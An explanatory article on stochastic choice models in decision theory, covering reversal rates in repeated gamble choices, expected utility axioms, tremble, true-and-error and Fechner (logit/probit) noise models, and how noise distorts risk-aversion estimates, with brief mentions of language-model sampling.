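# Stochastic choice models: telling noise from inconsistency in people and language models

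## Repeated choices and the need for a model of noise

A stochastic choice model describes mathematically how often a chooser picks one option over another. Economists and psychologists need such models because people often answer the same question differently when asked twice, while most theories of rational choice allow only one answer unless the person is exactly indifferent. This variation causes the most trouble in tests of rationality. If someone's answers break a rule that coherent preferences would satisfy, the cause may be the preferences themselves or a mistake in expressing them, and it is impossible to tell which from the answers alone. The same problem arises for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because they ordinarily produce answers by random sampling.

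### How often people switch

Most of the evidence concerns gambles. A gamble (or lottery) is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 60 per cent chance of $30 and otherwise nothing. For *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories* (1989), Camerer gave business students at the Wharton School a questionnaire with one pair of gambles on each of its thirteen pages. One pair appeared twice, and 31.6 per cent of 348 students reversed their choice on it. If they had tossed a coin for every answer, about 50 per cent would have done so.

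Other experiments gave similar figures. Blavatskyy (2007), in *Stochastic expected utility theory*, lists reversal rates of 26.5 per cent from Starmer and Sugden's 1989 experiment and 5 to 45 per cent from Wu's 1994 experiment. Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, put 100 pairs to their subjects on two occasions, and about 25 per cent of the answers changed, even though subjects could say they were indifferent. Camerer's students did not have that option, so some of their reversals may come from not caring which gamble they got, but Orme and Hey's result suggests that indifference cannot be the whole explanation.

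Forgetting seems to play a part in reversals. When the two copies of a pair came one after the other in Camerer's questionnaire, only 13.3 per cent of students reversed, though this group had just 30 students. With at most three other pairs in between, the rate was 24.1 per cent. Camerer took this as a sign that poor memory adds to unreliability. Alternatively, students who remember their first answer may simply repeat it, in which case the lower figure understates the noise. Playing one of their chosen gambles for real money made no detectable difference to how often students reversed.

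The reversal rate depends heavily on the gambles. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) showed 103 people in Zurich 37 pairs four times each, in scattered order. All but three people were inconsistent at least once, yet in 81 per cent of cases a person gave the same answer to a pair all four times. The remaining 19 per cent correspond to a reversal rate of only about 9 to 13 per cent, because a three-to-one split produces disagreement in half of the possible comparisons between two answers, and an even split in two thirds. Reanalysing an earlier experiment, the same researchers found inconsistency above 33 per cent for pairs whose expected values lay within $7.25 of each other, against less than 7 per cent for pairs at least $15 apart. The dissimilarity of the gambles also matters. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports that, across 10,420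 lottery problems, inconsistency fell as the difference in value grew relative to how dissimilar the two gambles were, even after controlling for the difference in value itself.

The often-cited range of 20 to 30 per cent partly reflects the gambles experimenters tend to use. Camerer designed all his small-stakes pairs to have equal expected values, which makes choosing between them nearly as hard as possible.

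### Expected utility and four axioms

The theory that most of these experiments set out to test is expected utility theory. It assigns a number u(x), a utility, to every outcome x, and it values a gamble at the average of these numbers, each weighted by its probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The chooser takes the option with the higher value. If utility is the square root of the dollar amount, for instance, $3,000 for sure is worth 54.8 and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 is worth 0.8 × 63.2 = 50.6, so the chooser takes the sure money although the gamble pays $200 more on average. This applies to what economists call risk, where the probabilities are known. Starmer (2000) separates risk from the more general category of uncertainty.

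Preferences that fit the formula must satisfy certain axioms. One is transitivity, which means that a person who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z.

Independence is less obvious. If someone prefers x to y, mixing both with the same third gamble in the same proportion should not change the preference. Suppose someone chooses between $3,000 for sure and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. If each option is then available only with a probability of one in four, the choice is between a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of $4,000. This divides both expected utilities by four (with the utility of nothing set at zero), so a person who took the sure $3,000 should take the 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Many people instead switch to the 20 per cent chance of $4,000. This pattern is called the common-ratio effect because both probabilities are scaled down by the same ratio.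 *How common is the common-ratio effect?* takes the example from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 work.

One gamble has first-order stochastic dominance over another if, for every sum of money, it gives at least as good a chance of winning that sum or more, and for some sum a better chance. For example, a 60 per cent chance of $20 dominates a 50 per cent chance of $20. Anyone who prefers more money to less should take the dominating gamble, whatever their attitude to risk.

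Independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns the effect of adding options, and is distinct from the similarly named independence axiom. A diner who prefers fish to steak should not switch to steak because the menu also lists chicken. The version for probabilities is stricter. If the diner picks fish twice as often as steak when those are the only options, the diner should still pick fish twice as often as steak when chicken is available. This stricter version comes from one particular family of noise models, not from expected utility theory.

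Since Maurice Allais's 1953 critique, theorists have mostly dropped independence and kept transitivity and dominance. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) tested the whole set of axioms together, one person at a time, and found that for the vast majority of subjects, departures from independence were small compared with departures from dominance or from a consistent ordering. Theories that relax only independence do not easily explain this result. It is also roughly what one would expect if much of the departure from the axioms were noise, because a person who answers partly at random will violate transitivity and dominance as well.

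### Why one inconsistent pair of answers proves little

The choice probability P(x,y) is the probability that a chooser picks x over y when offered both. A core theory is a deterministic account of preference, such as expected utility. A noise model, which economists also call a stochastic specification, is the rule that turns a core theory into choice probabilities.

Suppose a woman's preferences fit expected utility exactly. She prefers the sure $3,000 in the first problem above and, as the independence axiom requires, the 25 per cent chance of $3,000 in the second. But each time she chooses, she picks the option she prefers with a probability of only 0.8. If she answers the first problem twice, independently, she gives two different answers with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, which is almost exactly the reversal rate in Camerer's questionnaire. If she instead answers each problem once,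 the chance that her two answers violate independence is also 0.32. Half of that is the pattern from Kahneman and Tversky's illustration, and half is its mirror image. An experimenter who counted every such pair as a refutation would reject expected utility for about a third of people like her, even though their preferences satisfy it.

A natural remedy is to compare the rate of axiom violations with the rate at which people reverse their choice when the same problem is repeated. Camerer did this, using 13.3 per cent as the allowable error for adjacent problems and 24.1 per cent for problems less than four pairs apart. The comparison is sound if noise is equally strong in both problems, but the noise may differ when the second problem has smaller probabilities and a smaller gap in value.

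Repeating choices helps distinguish preferences from errors, because an axiom violation that reflects a person's preferences should recur in the same form, whereas a slip usually will not. To test transitivity, Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) gave each choice its own error rate, estimated from reversals between repeated presentations. They found few people who repeated an intransitive pattern, so they could retain the hypothesis that everyone was transitive. *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency to test models of risky decision making* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012), however, used a related method and found that most individuals systematically violated stochastic dominance even after allowing for random error.

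Both studies had to assume something about the errors, as any analysis must. If errors can be any size and can vary freely between questions, any set of answers is compatible with any core theory. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) points out that expected utility cannot be tested without restricting or modelling the random part of choice. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk*, argues that noise models are substantive hypotheses, which researchers can often test in their own right. Orme and Hey had reached a similar view after comparing several rivals to expected utility, writing that "perhaps we should now spend some time on thinking about the noise".

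### Where the randomness comes in

In a 2002 paper on stochastic theories of risky choice, Graham Loomes, Peter Moffatt and Robert Sugden divided a decision into three stages. The chooser selects a preference to act on, calculates what the options are worth under it, and carries out the choice. Randomness can enter at any stage, and each stage has its own model of it.

If the noise enters when the woman in the example selects a preference, the result is a random preference model. She follows a coherent ordering every time but may be more cautious on one occasion than on the next. If the noise enters when she compares the options' values, the result is a Fechner model. Her preferences stay the same, but she misjudges the difference in value, so she errs more often when the difference is small. If the noise enters when she carries out the choice, the result is a tremble, a fixed probability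 that she answers at random whatever the options are.

Some causes of noise are hard to classify. Blavatskyy mentions subjects who press the wrong key, which is clearly a tremble, but also subjects who tire during a long experiment and pay less attention. Tiredness could cause errors in calculation as easily as in execution. The division still matters because it affects what a choice reveals. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, point out that if preferences themselves are random, every choice reveals a preference, whereas if people make mistakes, a choice reveals only a preference plus an error. An adviser acting on someone's behalf would treat a reversal very differently in the two cases.

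Agranov and Ortoleva also argue that people sometimes switch on purpose, a cause outside the three stages. In an experiment published in 2017, they told subjects that each question would come several times in a row, and 71 per cent still varied their answers. When subjects could buy a coin toss, 29 per cent did so at least once. Someone who maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss between two gambles to the better of the two, so deliberate switching would be evidence against the core theory rather than noise.

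Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomise when offered the option, but they doubt that this explains ordinary reversals. Their Zurich subjects answered each of the 37 pairs four times. For every pair, they could then choose an urn with four balls, each standing for one of the two gambles, so that the available urns matched every possible frequency across four answers. If people had been mixing on purpose when they answered, they should have picked urns with the same proportions, and the data rejected that hypothesis. In another of their experiments, with 221 participants, people paid for a coin toss only 4.5 per cent of the time it was available, and 165 of them never did. Deliberate mixing is probably real, but it looks like a minor source of the switching that experimenters see when repeats are scattered and unannounced.

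### One person's variation and differences between people

Choice frequencies often come from a group of people who each answered once. Suppose 70 per cent of a group choose gamble A over gamble B. This could be because seven in ten always choose A and the rest always choose B, or because everyone chooses A with probability 0.7. Both cases give the same group figure, but if everyone chose again, nobody would switch in the first case, whereas 42 per cent would in the second.

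Most real groups lie somewhere between. If m is the average choice probability in the group and V is the variance of that probability from person to person, and if each person's two answers are independent of each other, then

reversal rate = 2m(1 − m) − 2V

If m is 0.7 and the reversal rate is 29 per cent, V is 0.065, which is a standard deviation of about 0.25. People therefore differ considerably in how strongly they lean towards A, and most of them still sometimes switch answers. A single round of answers gives m but not V, so it cannot separate differences in taste from noise.

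Group figures can therefore stay steady even when many individuals switch. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) uses data from people who faced 91 pairs of gambles at two different times and reversed, on average, slightly more than 29 per cent of their choices. The majority choice changed in only 4 pairs, all with similar expected values, because switches from A to B and from B to A largely cancelled out. Camerer preferred to analyse each subject's own pattern of answers, because comparing group averages requires assuming that everyone has the same tastes apart from random deviations.

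Confusing the two kinds of variation can have large consequences, as it has in the long-running dispute over preference reversals. In these experiments, people choose between a safer and a riskier gamble and also state what each is worth to them. The share who choose the safer gamble usually exceeds the share who value it more highly. Many psychologists have concluded that people have no stable preferences to measure, but different error rates in the two tasks could produce the same gap even if preferences were stable. If everyone prefers the safer gamble but errs 10 per cent of the time when choosing and 30 per cent of the time when stating values, then 90 per cent will choose the safer gamble and only 70 per cent will value it more highly.

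O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, identified which combinations of the two shares are compatible with stable preferences when people differ and both measurements are noisy. Even under their strictest assumptions, half of all conceivable combinations are compatible. Of 323 earlier experiments, 45 per cent fell outside the permitted region, and only 20 per cent did so by a statistically reliable margin. In newer data that linked each person's choices to their own valuations, however, they rejected stability in roughly 80 per cent of 84 groupings. Choices were the more risk-averse measure in only about half of the groupings, and valuations in the other half. These tests assume that tastes and noise are independent and follow a joint normal distribution, so a failure of that assumption could also produce a rejection.

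## Trembles: a fixed chance of answering at random

In the simplest model of noise, the answer is a coin flip with probability ω, and otherwise the person chooses what the core theory recommends. Since a coin flip picks the preferred option half the time, the error rate (the chance of choosing the less preferred option) is

e = ω/2

Someone who prefers x to y therefore chooses x with probability P(x,y) = 1 − ω/2, however slight or strong the preference.

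*The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories* (Harless and Camerer, 1994) used this model to compare theories of risky choice, with a single error rate for all questions and all subjects. *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) traces the idea to a 1971 paper on preference reversals by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who allowed different error rates for choosing and bidding. In 1989, John Conlisk reduced these to one rate for all choices.

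Birnbaum thinks the name "tremble" may mislead because it suggests that someone's hand slipped and pressed the wrong key. Birnbaum considers it more likely that people misread a problem, forget part of it or combine the numbers wrongly before they respond. The formula allows for any of these causes, as long as the error rate does not depend on the options.

If a person answers the same question twice and the errors are independent, the two answers differ when exactly one of them is an error. This can happen in two ways, each with probability e(1 − e), so

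reversal rate = 2e(1 − e)

The reversal rate is the same for people who prefer x and people who prefer y, so the mix of tastes in a group does not affect it. Solving the formula for the 31.6 per cent reversal rate in Camerer's questionnaire gives e ≈ 0.20 and ω ≈ 0.39, which means that students answered at random nearly two times in five. The model's central and least believable prediction is that errors are as common on easy questions as on hard ones. Under a constant rate, the same students would also pick $20 over $50 about one time in five.

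### Comparing theories by patterns of answers

Harless and Camerer's method for judging theories uses the whole pattern of a person's answers. They wanted to improve on the usual method, which counted the answers that agreed with each theory and ignored any regularity in the rest.

If S stands for choosing the safer gamble and R for choosing the riskier one, the two common-ratio problems from the previous section allow four patterns: SS, SR, RS and RR. Expected utility permits only SS and RR as true preferences, so SR and RS can arise only by error. A person whose true pattern is SS produces SR by answering the first problem correctly and the second wrongly, which has probability (1 − e)e. A person whose true pattern is RR produces SR by answering the first wrongly and the second correctly, which has the same probability. Expected utility with trembles thus implies that SR and RS are equally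 common, whatever share of people prefer the safer gamble. If e is 0.15, each should make up 12.75 per cent of the answers. A sample with 25 per cent SR and 5 per cent RS would be hard to reconcile with this, and a theory that permits SR as a true preference would fit better.

In general, if someone answers k questions and the observed pattern of answers differs from their true pattern in d places, the observed pattern has probability e^d (1 − e)^(k − d). Its predicted frequency is the average of this probability over the true patterns that a theory permits, weighted by the share of people who hold each. Harless and Camerer estimated the shares and the error rate e by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed answers most probable.

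Letting a theory permit more patterns of choice can never worsen its fit, but a theory that permits every pattern explains nothing. Harless and Camerer therefore weighed fit against parsimony across 23 data sets. They identified four theories, each the best choice for a different penalty on complexity. As the penalty rises, the best choice moves from mixed fanning (people become more risk-averse as gambles improve, up to a point, and less so beyond it) to prospect theory (people distort probabilities), then to expected utility, and finally to expected value (the plain average payoff). Expected utility thus remained a reasonable choice for someone who wanted a simple theory, although that conclusion depends on the error rate being constant.

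### Evidence against a constant rate

The predicted reversal rate, 2e(1 − e), does not depend on people's tastes, so researchers can test a constant error rate without settling which core theory is right. They ask several questions twice and check whether the reversal rates match. In the data of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues they did not match, because inconsistency fell steeply as expected values moved apart. A constant error rate could still produce this pattern if more people were indifferent when gambles are close in value, since indifferent people reverse half the time. But raising the reversal rate from 10 to 30 per cent in this way would require half of all people to be exactly indifferent.

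In *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, Loomes and Sugden (1998) had participants answer each problem twice and compared three models of noise. They concluded that Harless and Camerer's model "generally performs poorly".

Ballinger and Wilcox (1997), in *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, tested six restrictions on choice probabilities with common-ratio problems. These problems can test for a constant error rate because scaling down the probabilities shrinks the difference in value between the gambles, which should not affect a constant rate. Two of the restrictions held, one for group data and one for individual data. All the restrictions on how people may differ failed, including the extreme one that everyone has the same error rate. Models of group data get their power from such restrictions.

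Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, found more support for trembles. They fitted nine theories of choice to the answers of each of the 80 people in Orme and Hey's experiment, once with a constant error rate and once with a normally distributed error in the comparison of values. After a penalty for extra parameters, the constant rate generally did better when paired with a suitable theory, but the results varied greatly from person to person. For two of the first four people, all nine fits with a constant rate beat all nine with errors in comparison, while for another person eight of the best nine fits used errors in comparison. Carbone and Hey concluded that looking for one best model for everyone would be seriously misleading.

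This result supports Harless and Camerer less than it may appear to, because Carbone and Hey let each person have a separate error rate and so did not test a common one. The experiment also had no questions in which one gamble was better in every respect, which is where a constant error rate is least plausible. According to Wilcox's *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, every pair set a safer gamble against a riskier one.

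The assumption matters because a wrong error rate can produce a false violation of expected utility. Suppose everyone obeys expected utility, 80 per cent of people truly prefer the safer gamble in both common-ratio problems, and people err 5 per cent of the time on the first problem and 25 per cent on the second, where the values are closer. About 20 per cent will then choose the safer gamble in the first problem and the riskier one in the second (SR), and only 8 per cent will do the reverse (RS). An analyst who assumed equal error rates would conclude that some people truly have SR preferences, when nobody does. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca (2018), in *TEMAP2.R*, warn that a single round of answers cannot settle such cases.

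### A separate error rate for each question

Birnbaum's true-and-error model also assumes a true preference plus an occasional error, but it gives each question its own error rate. To estimate these rates, the experimenter asks every question at least twice in the same session, with other questions in between. The model assumes that a person's true preference stays fixed during the session, so it attributes any reversal between the repeats to error.

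For one question with options A and B, let p be the share of people who truly prefer A. Someone who chooses A twice either prefers A and made no error or prefers B and erred both times:

P(A twice) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(B twice) = pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²

P(switch) = 2e(1 − e)

Suppose 60 per cent of people choose A twice, 22 per cent choose B twice and 18 per cent switch. Solving 2e(1 − e) = 0.18 gives e = 0.10 (the model requires an error rate below one half, which rules out the other solution, 0.90). The first equation then becomes 0.81p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.60, so p = 0.59/0.80, or about 0.74. The second equation gives 22 per cent, as it should.

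In this example, 69 per cent of the individual answers are A, which understates the support for A because errors pull choice frequencies towards one half. If everyone instead chose A with probability 0.69 each time, the answers would be less consistent, and 43 per cent would switch rather than 18. Birnbaum emphasises that errors in the model are independent of one another but answers are not, because a person's answers reflect the same true preference.

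Birnbaum and Bahra use two invented people to show why the raw rate of violations can mislead. Both answer a pair of similar questions testing stochastic dominance in each of 20 blocks of trials. Jane violates dominance in 13 of her 40 choices, and Joe in 12. Jane gives conflicting answers in 9 blocks, which implies an error rate of 0.34. Someone who errs that often and never truly prefers the dominated gamble should violate dominance on both questions in about 2.3 of the 20 blocks. Jane does so in 2, so her violations could all be mistakes. Joe gives conflicting answers in only 4 blocks, which implies an error rate of about 0.11. At that rate, errors alone should produce double violations in only about 0.25 of the 20 blocks, but Joe has them in 4. Under the model, Joe therefore truly prefers the dominated gamble in about 24 per cent of the blocks, although he violates dominance less often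 than Jane.

In Joe's case, p is a share of blocks rather than people, because a person's true preference may change between blocks. Birnbaum reports that some people reversed all their answers to 20 problems from one block to another, which independent errors would almost never produce. Such reversals are evidence against the assumption, made in some tests of transitivity, that answers are independent.

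Experimenters can test the model even with a single repeated question. The model requires switches from A to B to be as common as switches from B to A, and the two answers to conflict in fewer than half of the blocks. Someone who switches in 16 of 20 blocks, 14 times in the same direction, violates both requirements.

Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca applied the model to 107 people who answered two problems twice each. In the first problem, the safer gamble paid $48 with probability 0.2 and the riskier one paid $96 with probability 0.1; both paid $4 otherwise. In the second, the safer gamble paid $96 with probability 0.8 and $48 otherwise, and the riskier one paid $96 with probability 0.9 and $4 otherwise. The difference in expected utility between the safer and the riskier gamble is the same in both problems, so anyone who obeys expected utility should take the safer gamble in both or the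 riskier gamble in both. But 43 people took the riskier gamble in the first problem and the safer one in the second, and did so both times.

With a separate error rate for each question, the estimated share of people who truly held this pattern was 65 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 53 to 76). Expected utility failed even when Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca let the error rate depend on which gamble a person truly preferred. That version, the most flexible they tried, predicted that only 21 people would show the pattern twice. Yet a single error rate of 0.13 for both questions described the data about as well as separate rates. Both questions involved simple gambles with two outcomes, and they caution that questions of unequal complexity may need separate rates. A constant rate may therefore be a fair approximation for similar questions, even though it fails across a wide range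 of them.

The estimates depend on the assumption that errors on the two occasions are independent. If people remembered their first answer and repeated it, the estimated error rate would be too low. If a badly worded question causes someone to make the same mistake twice, the model treats the mistake as a true preference. The error rates are also free parameters, so the model doesn't explain why one question has a higher rate than another or predict the rate for a new question. In its usual form, the model also assigns the same chance of error on a question to someone who slightly prefers A and someone who strongly prefers A.

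### Trembles inside other models

Although a constant tremble cannot account for all the noise in people's choices, researchers often add a small one to other noise models. Wilcox writes the combination as

P = (1 − ω)Pᶜ + ω/2

where Pᶜ is what Wilcox terms the considered choice probability, the one that applies when the person attends to the question. Another noise model supplies Pᶜ, and it can vary with the options. If ω is 0.04, a considered probability of 0.9 becomes 0.884 and a certainty becomes 0.98. Trembles pull every probability slightly towards one half but never past it, so they do not change which option a person chooses more often.

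Adding a tremble makes a model less sensitive to careless answers. Some noise models give certain choices, such as taking a dominated gamble, a probability of exactly zero, so a single careless answer would refute the model. Others give such choices a tiny probability, which can distort the estimates. If a model puts the chance of picking $20 over $50 at one in 100,000, maximum likelihood will accommodate one such slip by raising the estimated noise on every other question. A 2 per cent tremble raises the chance of that slip to at least one in 100, so the slip has little effect on the other estimates.

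*Testing for the Presence of a Tremble in Economic Experiments* (Moffatt and Peters, 2001) adapts three standard statistical tests to check whether a data set needs a tremble. Wilcox notes that researchers can also let the size of the tremble, ω, fall as people gain experience with the task.

In these combined models, the easiest questions provide most of the information about ω, because when Pᶜ is close to one, a wrong answer is probably due to a tremble. If people got 1 per cent of such questions wrong, ω would be about 2 per cent, whereas explaining the reversals in Camerer's questionnaire by trembles alone requires an ω of 39 per cent.

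## Fechner models: noise in the comparison of values

In a Fechner model, people make more mistakes when two options are close in value than when they are far apart. The name honours Gustav Fechner, a nineteenth-century psychologist who studied how well people detect small differences between physical stimuli such as weights. Someone with a weight in each hand rarely errs if one is twice as heavy as the other, but has to guess if they are nearly equal. The model applies the same idea to utilities:

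P(x,y) = F(u(x) − u(y))

Here F is an increasing function that satisfies F(t) + F(−t) = 1, so P(x,y) and P(y,x) add up to one, and each equals one half when u(x) = u(y). If x and y are gambles, u is usually expected utility, but any theory that gives each gamble a single value can be used.

Most researchers use one of two shapes for F. The probit model uses Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, and the logit model uses the logistic function:

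Probit: P(x,y) = Φ((u(x) − u(y))/σ)

Logit: P(x,y) = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(u(x) − u(y))))

A larger σ means more noise, and a larger λ means more precision. At λ = 0 every choice is a coin flip, and when λ is large, the person almost always takes the better option.

### Weak, strong and strict utility

Theorists use three similar names for assumptions of different strength. The weakest is weak utility, which *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice* (Ryan, 2019) defines as P(x,y) ≥ ½ exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). It requires people to choose the better option at least half the time but doesn't otherwise limit how often they err.

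Strong utility is the Fechner model. It requires the probability of choosing one option over another to depend only on the difference in their utilities, through the same strictly increasing function F for every pair.

Strict utility, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce introduced, gives each option a positive number v and sets

P(x,y) = v(x)/(v(x) + v(y))

Dividing the top and bottom of Luce's ratio, v(x)/(v(x) + v(y)), by v(x) gives 1/(1 + e^(−(ln v(x) − ln v(y)))), which is a logit in the logarithm of v. Conversely, setting v(x) = e^(λu(x)) puts any logit model in Luce's form. Every strict utility model is therefore a strong utility model, and every strong utility model is also a weak one.

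The reverse does not hold. A constant tremble satisfies weak utility but not strong utility, because the error rate stays the same as the difference in value grows. The probit satisfies strong utility but not strict utility. Under Luce's formula, odds multiply. If x beats y 75 per cent of the time (odds of 3 to 1) and y beats z equally often, x must beat z with odds of 9 to 1, or 90 per cent of the time. The probit gives 91 per cent. With differences this small, researchers usually choose between the two for convenience.

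Luce's formula does not specify v. If v is e^(λu), choice probabilities depend only on differences in expected utility. They depend only on ratios if v is expected utility raised to a power, as in a 2002 study by Charles Holt and Susan Laury. In that case, an option with an expected utility of 200 is chosen over one with 100 exactly as often as an option with 2 is chosen over one with 1. Wilcox (2011), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, reserves the label "strict utility" for the ratio version when comparing estimates, although both versions fit Luce's definition.

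For longer menus, the formula's denominator is the sum of all the v's. Adding an option lowers the other probabilities by the same proportion, as the stricter version of independence of irrelevant alternatives requires. Computer scientists call the same formula softmax, and language models use it to sample their next token.

Expected utility with Fechner noise makes a prediction that researchers can test without knowing anyone's utilities. Suppose two gambles both pay nothing with probability 0.75 and differ only in what they pay otherwise. If both instead paid $3,000 with that probability, the difference in expected utility would stay the same, and so should the choice probability. Loomes and Sugden's 1998 data reject this prediction, but Ryan points out that either expected utility or the noise model could be wrong.

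Ryan therefore splits the prediction into two weaker conditions. To test the one about noise, people choose between gamble a and a mixture that gives a 70 per cent of the time and b otherwise, and then between b and a mixture that gives b 70 per cent of the time and a otherwise. They should choose a over the first mixture exactly as often as they choose the second mixture over b, and the same should hold for any other proportions. If people satisfied this condition but failed the original test, the error would be in the assumption of expected utility.

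### Deriving the logit from random errors

The logit formula follows from a particular assumption about errors. Suppose a person perceives each option's value as λu plus a random error, draws the two errors independently, and takes the option with the higher perceived value. Let each error follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random draws. The probability that such an error falls below t is

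G(t) = exp(−e^(−t))

and its density is g(t) = e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)).

Write d for λ(u(x) − u(y)). The person chooses x if the error on y is smaller than the error on x plus d. If the error on x is t, this happens with probability G(t + d). Averaging over all values of t gives

P(x,y) = ∫ G(t + d) g(t) dt = ∫ e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)(1 + e^(−d))) dt

Substituting s = e^(−t) reduces this to the integral of exp(−s(1 + e^(−d))) from zero to infinity, which is

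P(x,y) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

This is the logit model. Course notes from EPFL give the variance of one such error as π²/6, so the difference between two errors has a standard deviation of about 1.81, or 1.81/λ in units of utility.

Independent normal errors likewise give the probit, and drawing both errors independently from any other continuous distribution also gives a Fechner model. Apesteguia and Ballester (2014), in *Discrete Choice Estimation of Risk Aversion*, call these random utility models. Others use that name for any model in which the option with the highest randomly drawn utility is chosen, even if the errors are dependent.

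### Errors near indifference

If someone cares only about expected value and chooses by a logit with λ = 0.2 per dollar, the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of about $9.

| Difference in expected value | Chance of choosing the better option | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 50.05% | 50.0% |
| $1 | 55.0% | 49.5% |
| $5 | 73.1% | 39.3% |
| $10 | 88.1% | 21.0% |
| $20 | 98.2% | 3.5% |

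In a Fechner model, most errors occur when the options are close in value, so choosing the worse one loses little. The reversal rate also falls steeply as the difference in value grows, as it did in the data of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues. The model produces this pattern without assuming that many people are exactly indifferent.

The first row shows a weakness in the model. Suppose one gamble pays $20 or $40 on the toss of a coin, and another pays $20.01 or $40.01 on the same toss. The second pays a penny more whatever happens, and anyone who reads the two descriptions can see that. But because the difference in expected value is only a penny, the model predicts that people will choose the worse gamble 49.95 per cent of the time. Even if the better gamble paid a dollar more in every outcome, the model predicts that people would choose it only 55 per cent of the time.

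The formula does not account for how easy two gambles are to compare. Two gambles that are identical except for a penny get the same choice probability as two unrelated gambles whose values differ by a penny. According to Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk*, the basic Fechner model implies far more violations of dominance than experimenters usually observe. Adding a tremble in the usual way increases the predicted violations, because it pulls choice probabilities towards one half. Wilcox instead treats dominated gambles as a separate class, in which people err only by trembling.

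### More risk-averse people who gamble more

Economists often use Fechner models to measure how much people dislike risk. They assume a utility function with one adjustable number, r, and estimate r from choices. Two especially common families are constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), where u(x) = (1 − e^(−rx))/r, and constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), where u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1 − r), or ln x when r is 1. In both, a person with a higher r would accept a smaller sure sum in place of any gamble. Even so, in a Fechner model, people with a higher r do not necessarily choose gambles less often.

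Apesteguia and Ballester illustrate the problem with a choice between $2 for sure and a gamble that pays $21 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. They use CARA utility and a logit with λ = 2. The table shows the implications for five people.

| r | Sure sum as good as the gamble | Utility of gamble minus utility of $2 | Chance of taking the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.00 | +1.00 | 88% |
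| 0.1 | $1.90 | −0.08 | 46% |
| 0.32 | $1.33 | −0.39 | 31% |
| 1 | $1.11 | −0.20 | 40% |
| 2 | $1.05 | −0.05 | 47% |

The person with r = 2 would trade the gamble for $1.05, and the person with r = 0.32 would want $1.33. Yet the model predicts that the first will take the gamble 47 per cent of the time and the second only 31 per cent.

This happens because CARA utility can never exceed 1/r. When r is high, even $1 brings a person close to this limit, so the utilities of $1, $2 and $21 are all nearly equal. The noise stays the same size and is now much larger than the differences between them. In the model, a cautious person who strongly dislikes the gamble therefore appears nearly indifferent.

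This makes r hard to estimate. If someone takes the gamble 40 per cent of the time, two quite different values of r fit equally well. If someone never takes it, no value fits, because the predicted frequency never falls below 31 per cent. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that such a turning point exists for CARA and CRRA utility under any continuous error distribution, whenever one gamble is clearly riskier than the other. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (2018) extends the criticism to models of time preference, where the estimated number measures patience.

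Wilcox traces the problem to the units of utility. Multiplying someone's utilities by ten doesn't change how they rank gambles in expected utility theory, but it makes them ten times as precise in a Fechner model. The standard definition of greater risk aversion determines how ratios of utility differences compare between people, but the noise acts on the differences themselves. Wilcox tried five common ways of scaling CRRA utility with equal noise for everyone. Under none of them did the model predict in every case that more risk-averse people would choose the safer gamble more often.

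Noise differs between people, but estimating it for each person does not always solve this problem. Wilcox made these estimates using data from a 2001 experiment in which John Hey had 53 people make 500 choices each, over sums from nothing to £150. People with higher estimated risk aversion also had higher estimated precision, and the relationship was just strong enough to restore the right order for those gambles. It would not have been strong enough if the same people had chosen between gambles paying £100, £150 and £200.

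Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, prove that no adjustment of this kind can work in general. In one of their examples, Anne has CRRA utility with r = 0.8 and Bob with r = 0.3. Both choose according to a probit model, with a noise variance of 0.5 for Anne and 1 for Bob. Offered $14 for sure or an even chance of $6 or $22, Anne takes the sure amount 64 per cent of the time and Bob 63 per cent. Tripling all the amounts raises these figures to 68 per cent for Anne and 77 per cent for Bob.

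With these values of r, multiplying all the sums by k multiplies Anne's utility difference by k^0.2 and Bob's by k^0.7. Bob's difference grows faster, so it eventually overtakes Anne's, however much more precise Anne is. Here, raising the stakes by about 16 per cent is enough. Sung and Wincelberg show that such reversals occur for any two different CARA utilities, or any two different CRRA utilities, whatever increasing function F each person has. The reversals persist even if the noise varies from one pair of gambles to the next, as long as similar pairs have similar noise. A constant tremble does not meet this condition and can avoid the reversals, provided the more risk-averse person has the lower error rate.

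Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, argue that the standard these models fail is too strict because it rules out every reversal. Even without noise, a more risk-averse person will not always pay more to exchange a gamble for a less risky one that still carries some risk. This objection is fair for choices between two gambles, but it does not apply to the example of Anne and Bob, where the safer option is a sure sum.

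### Changing the utility function

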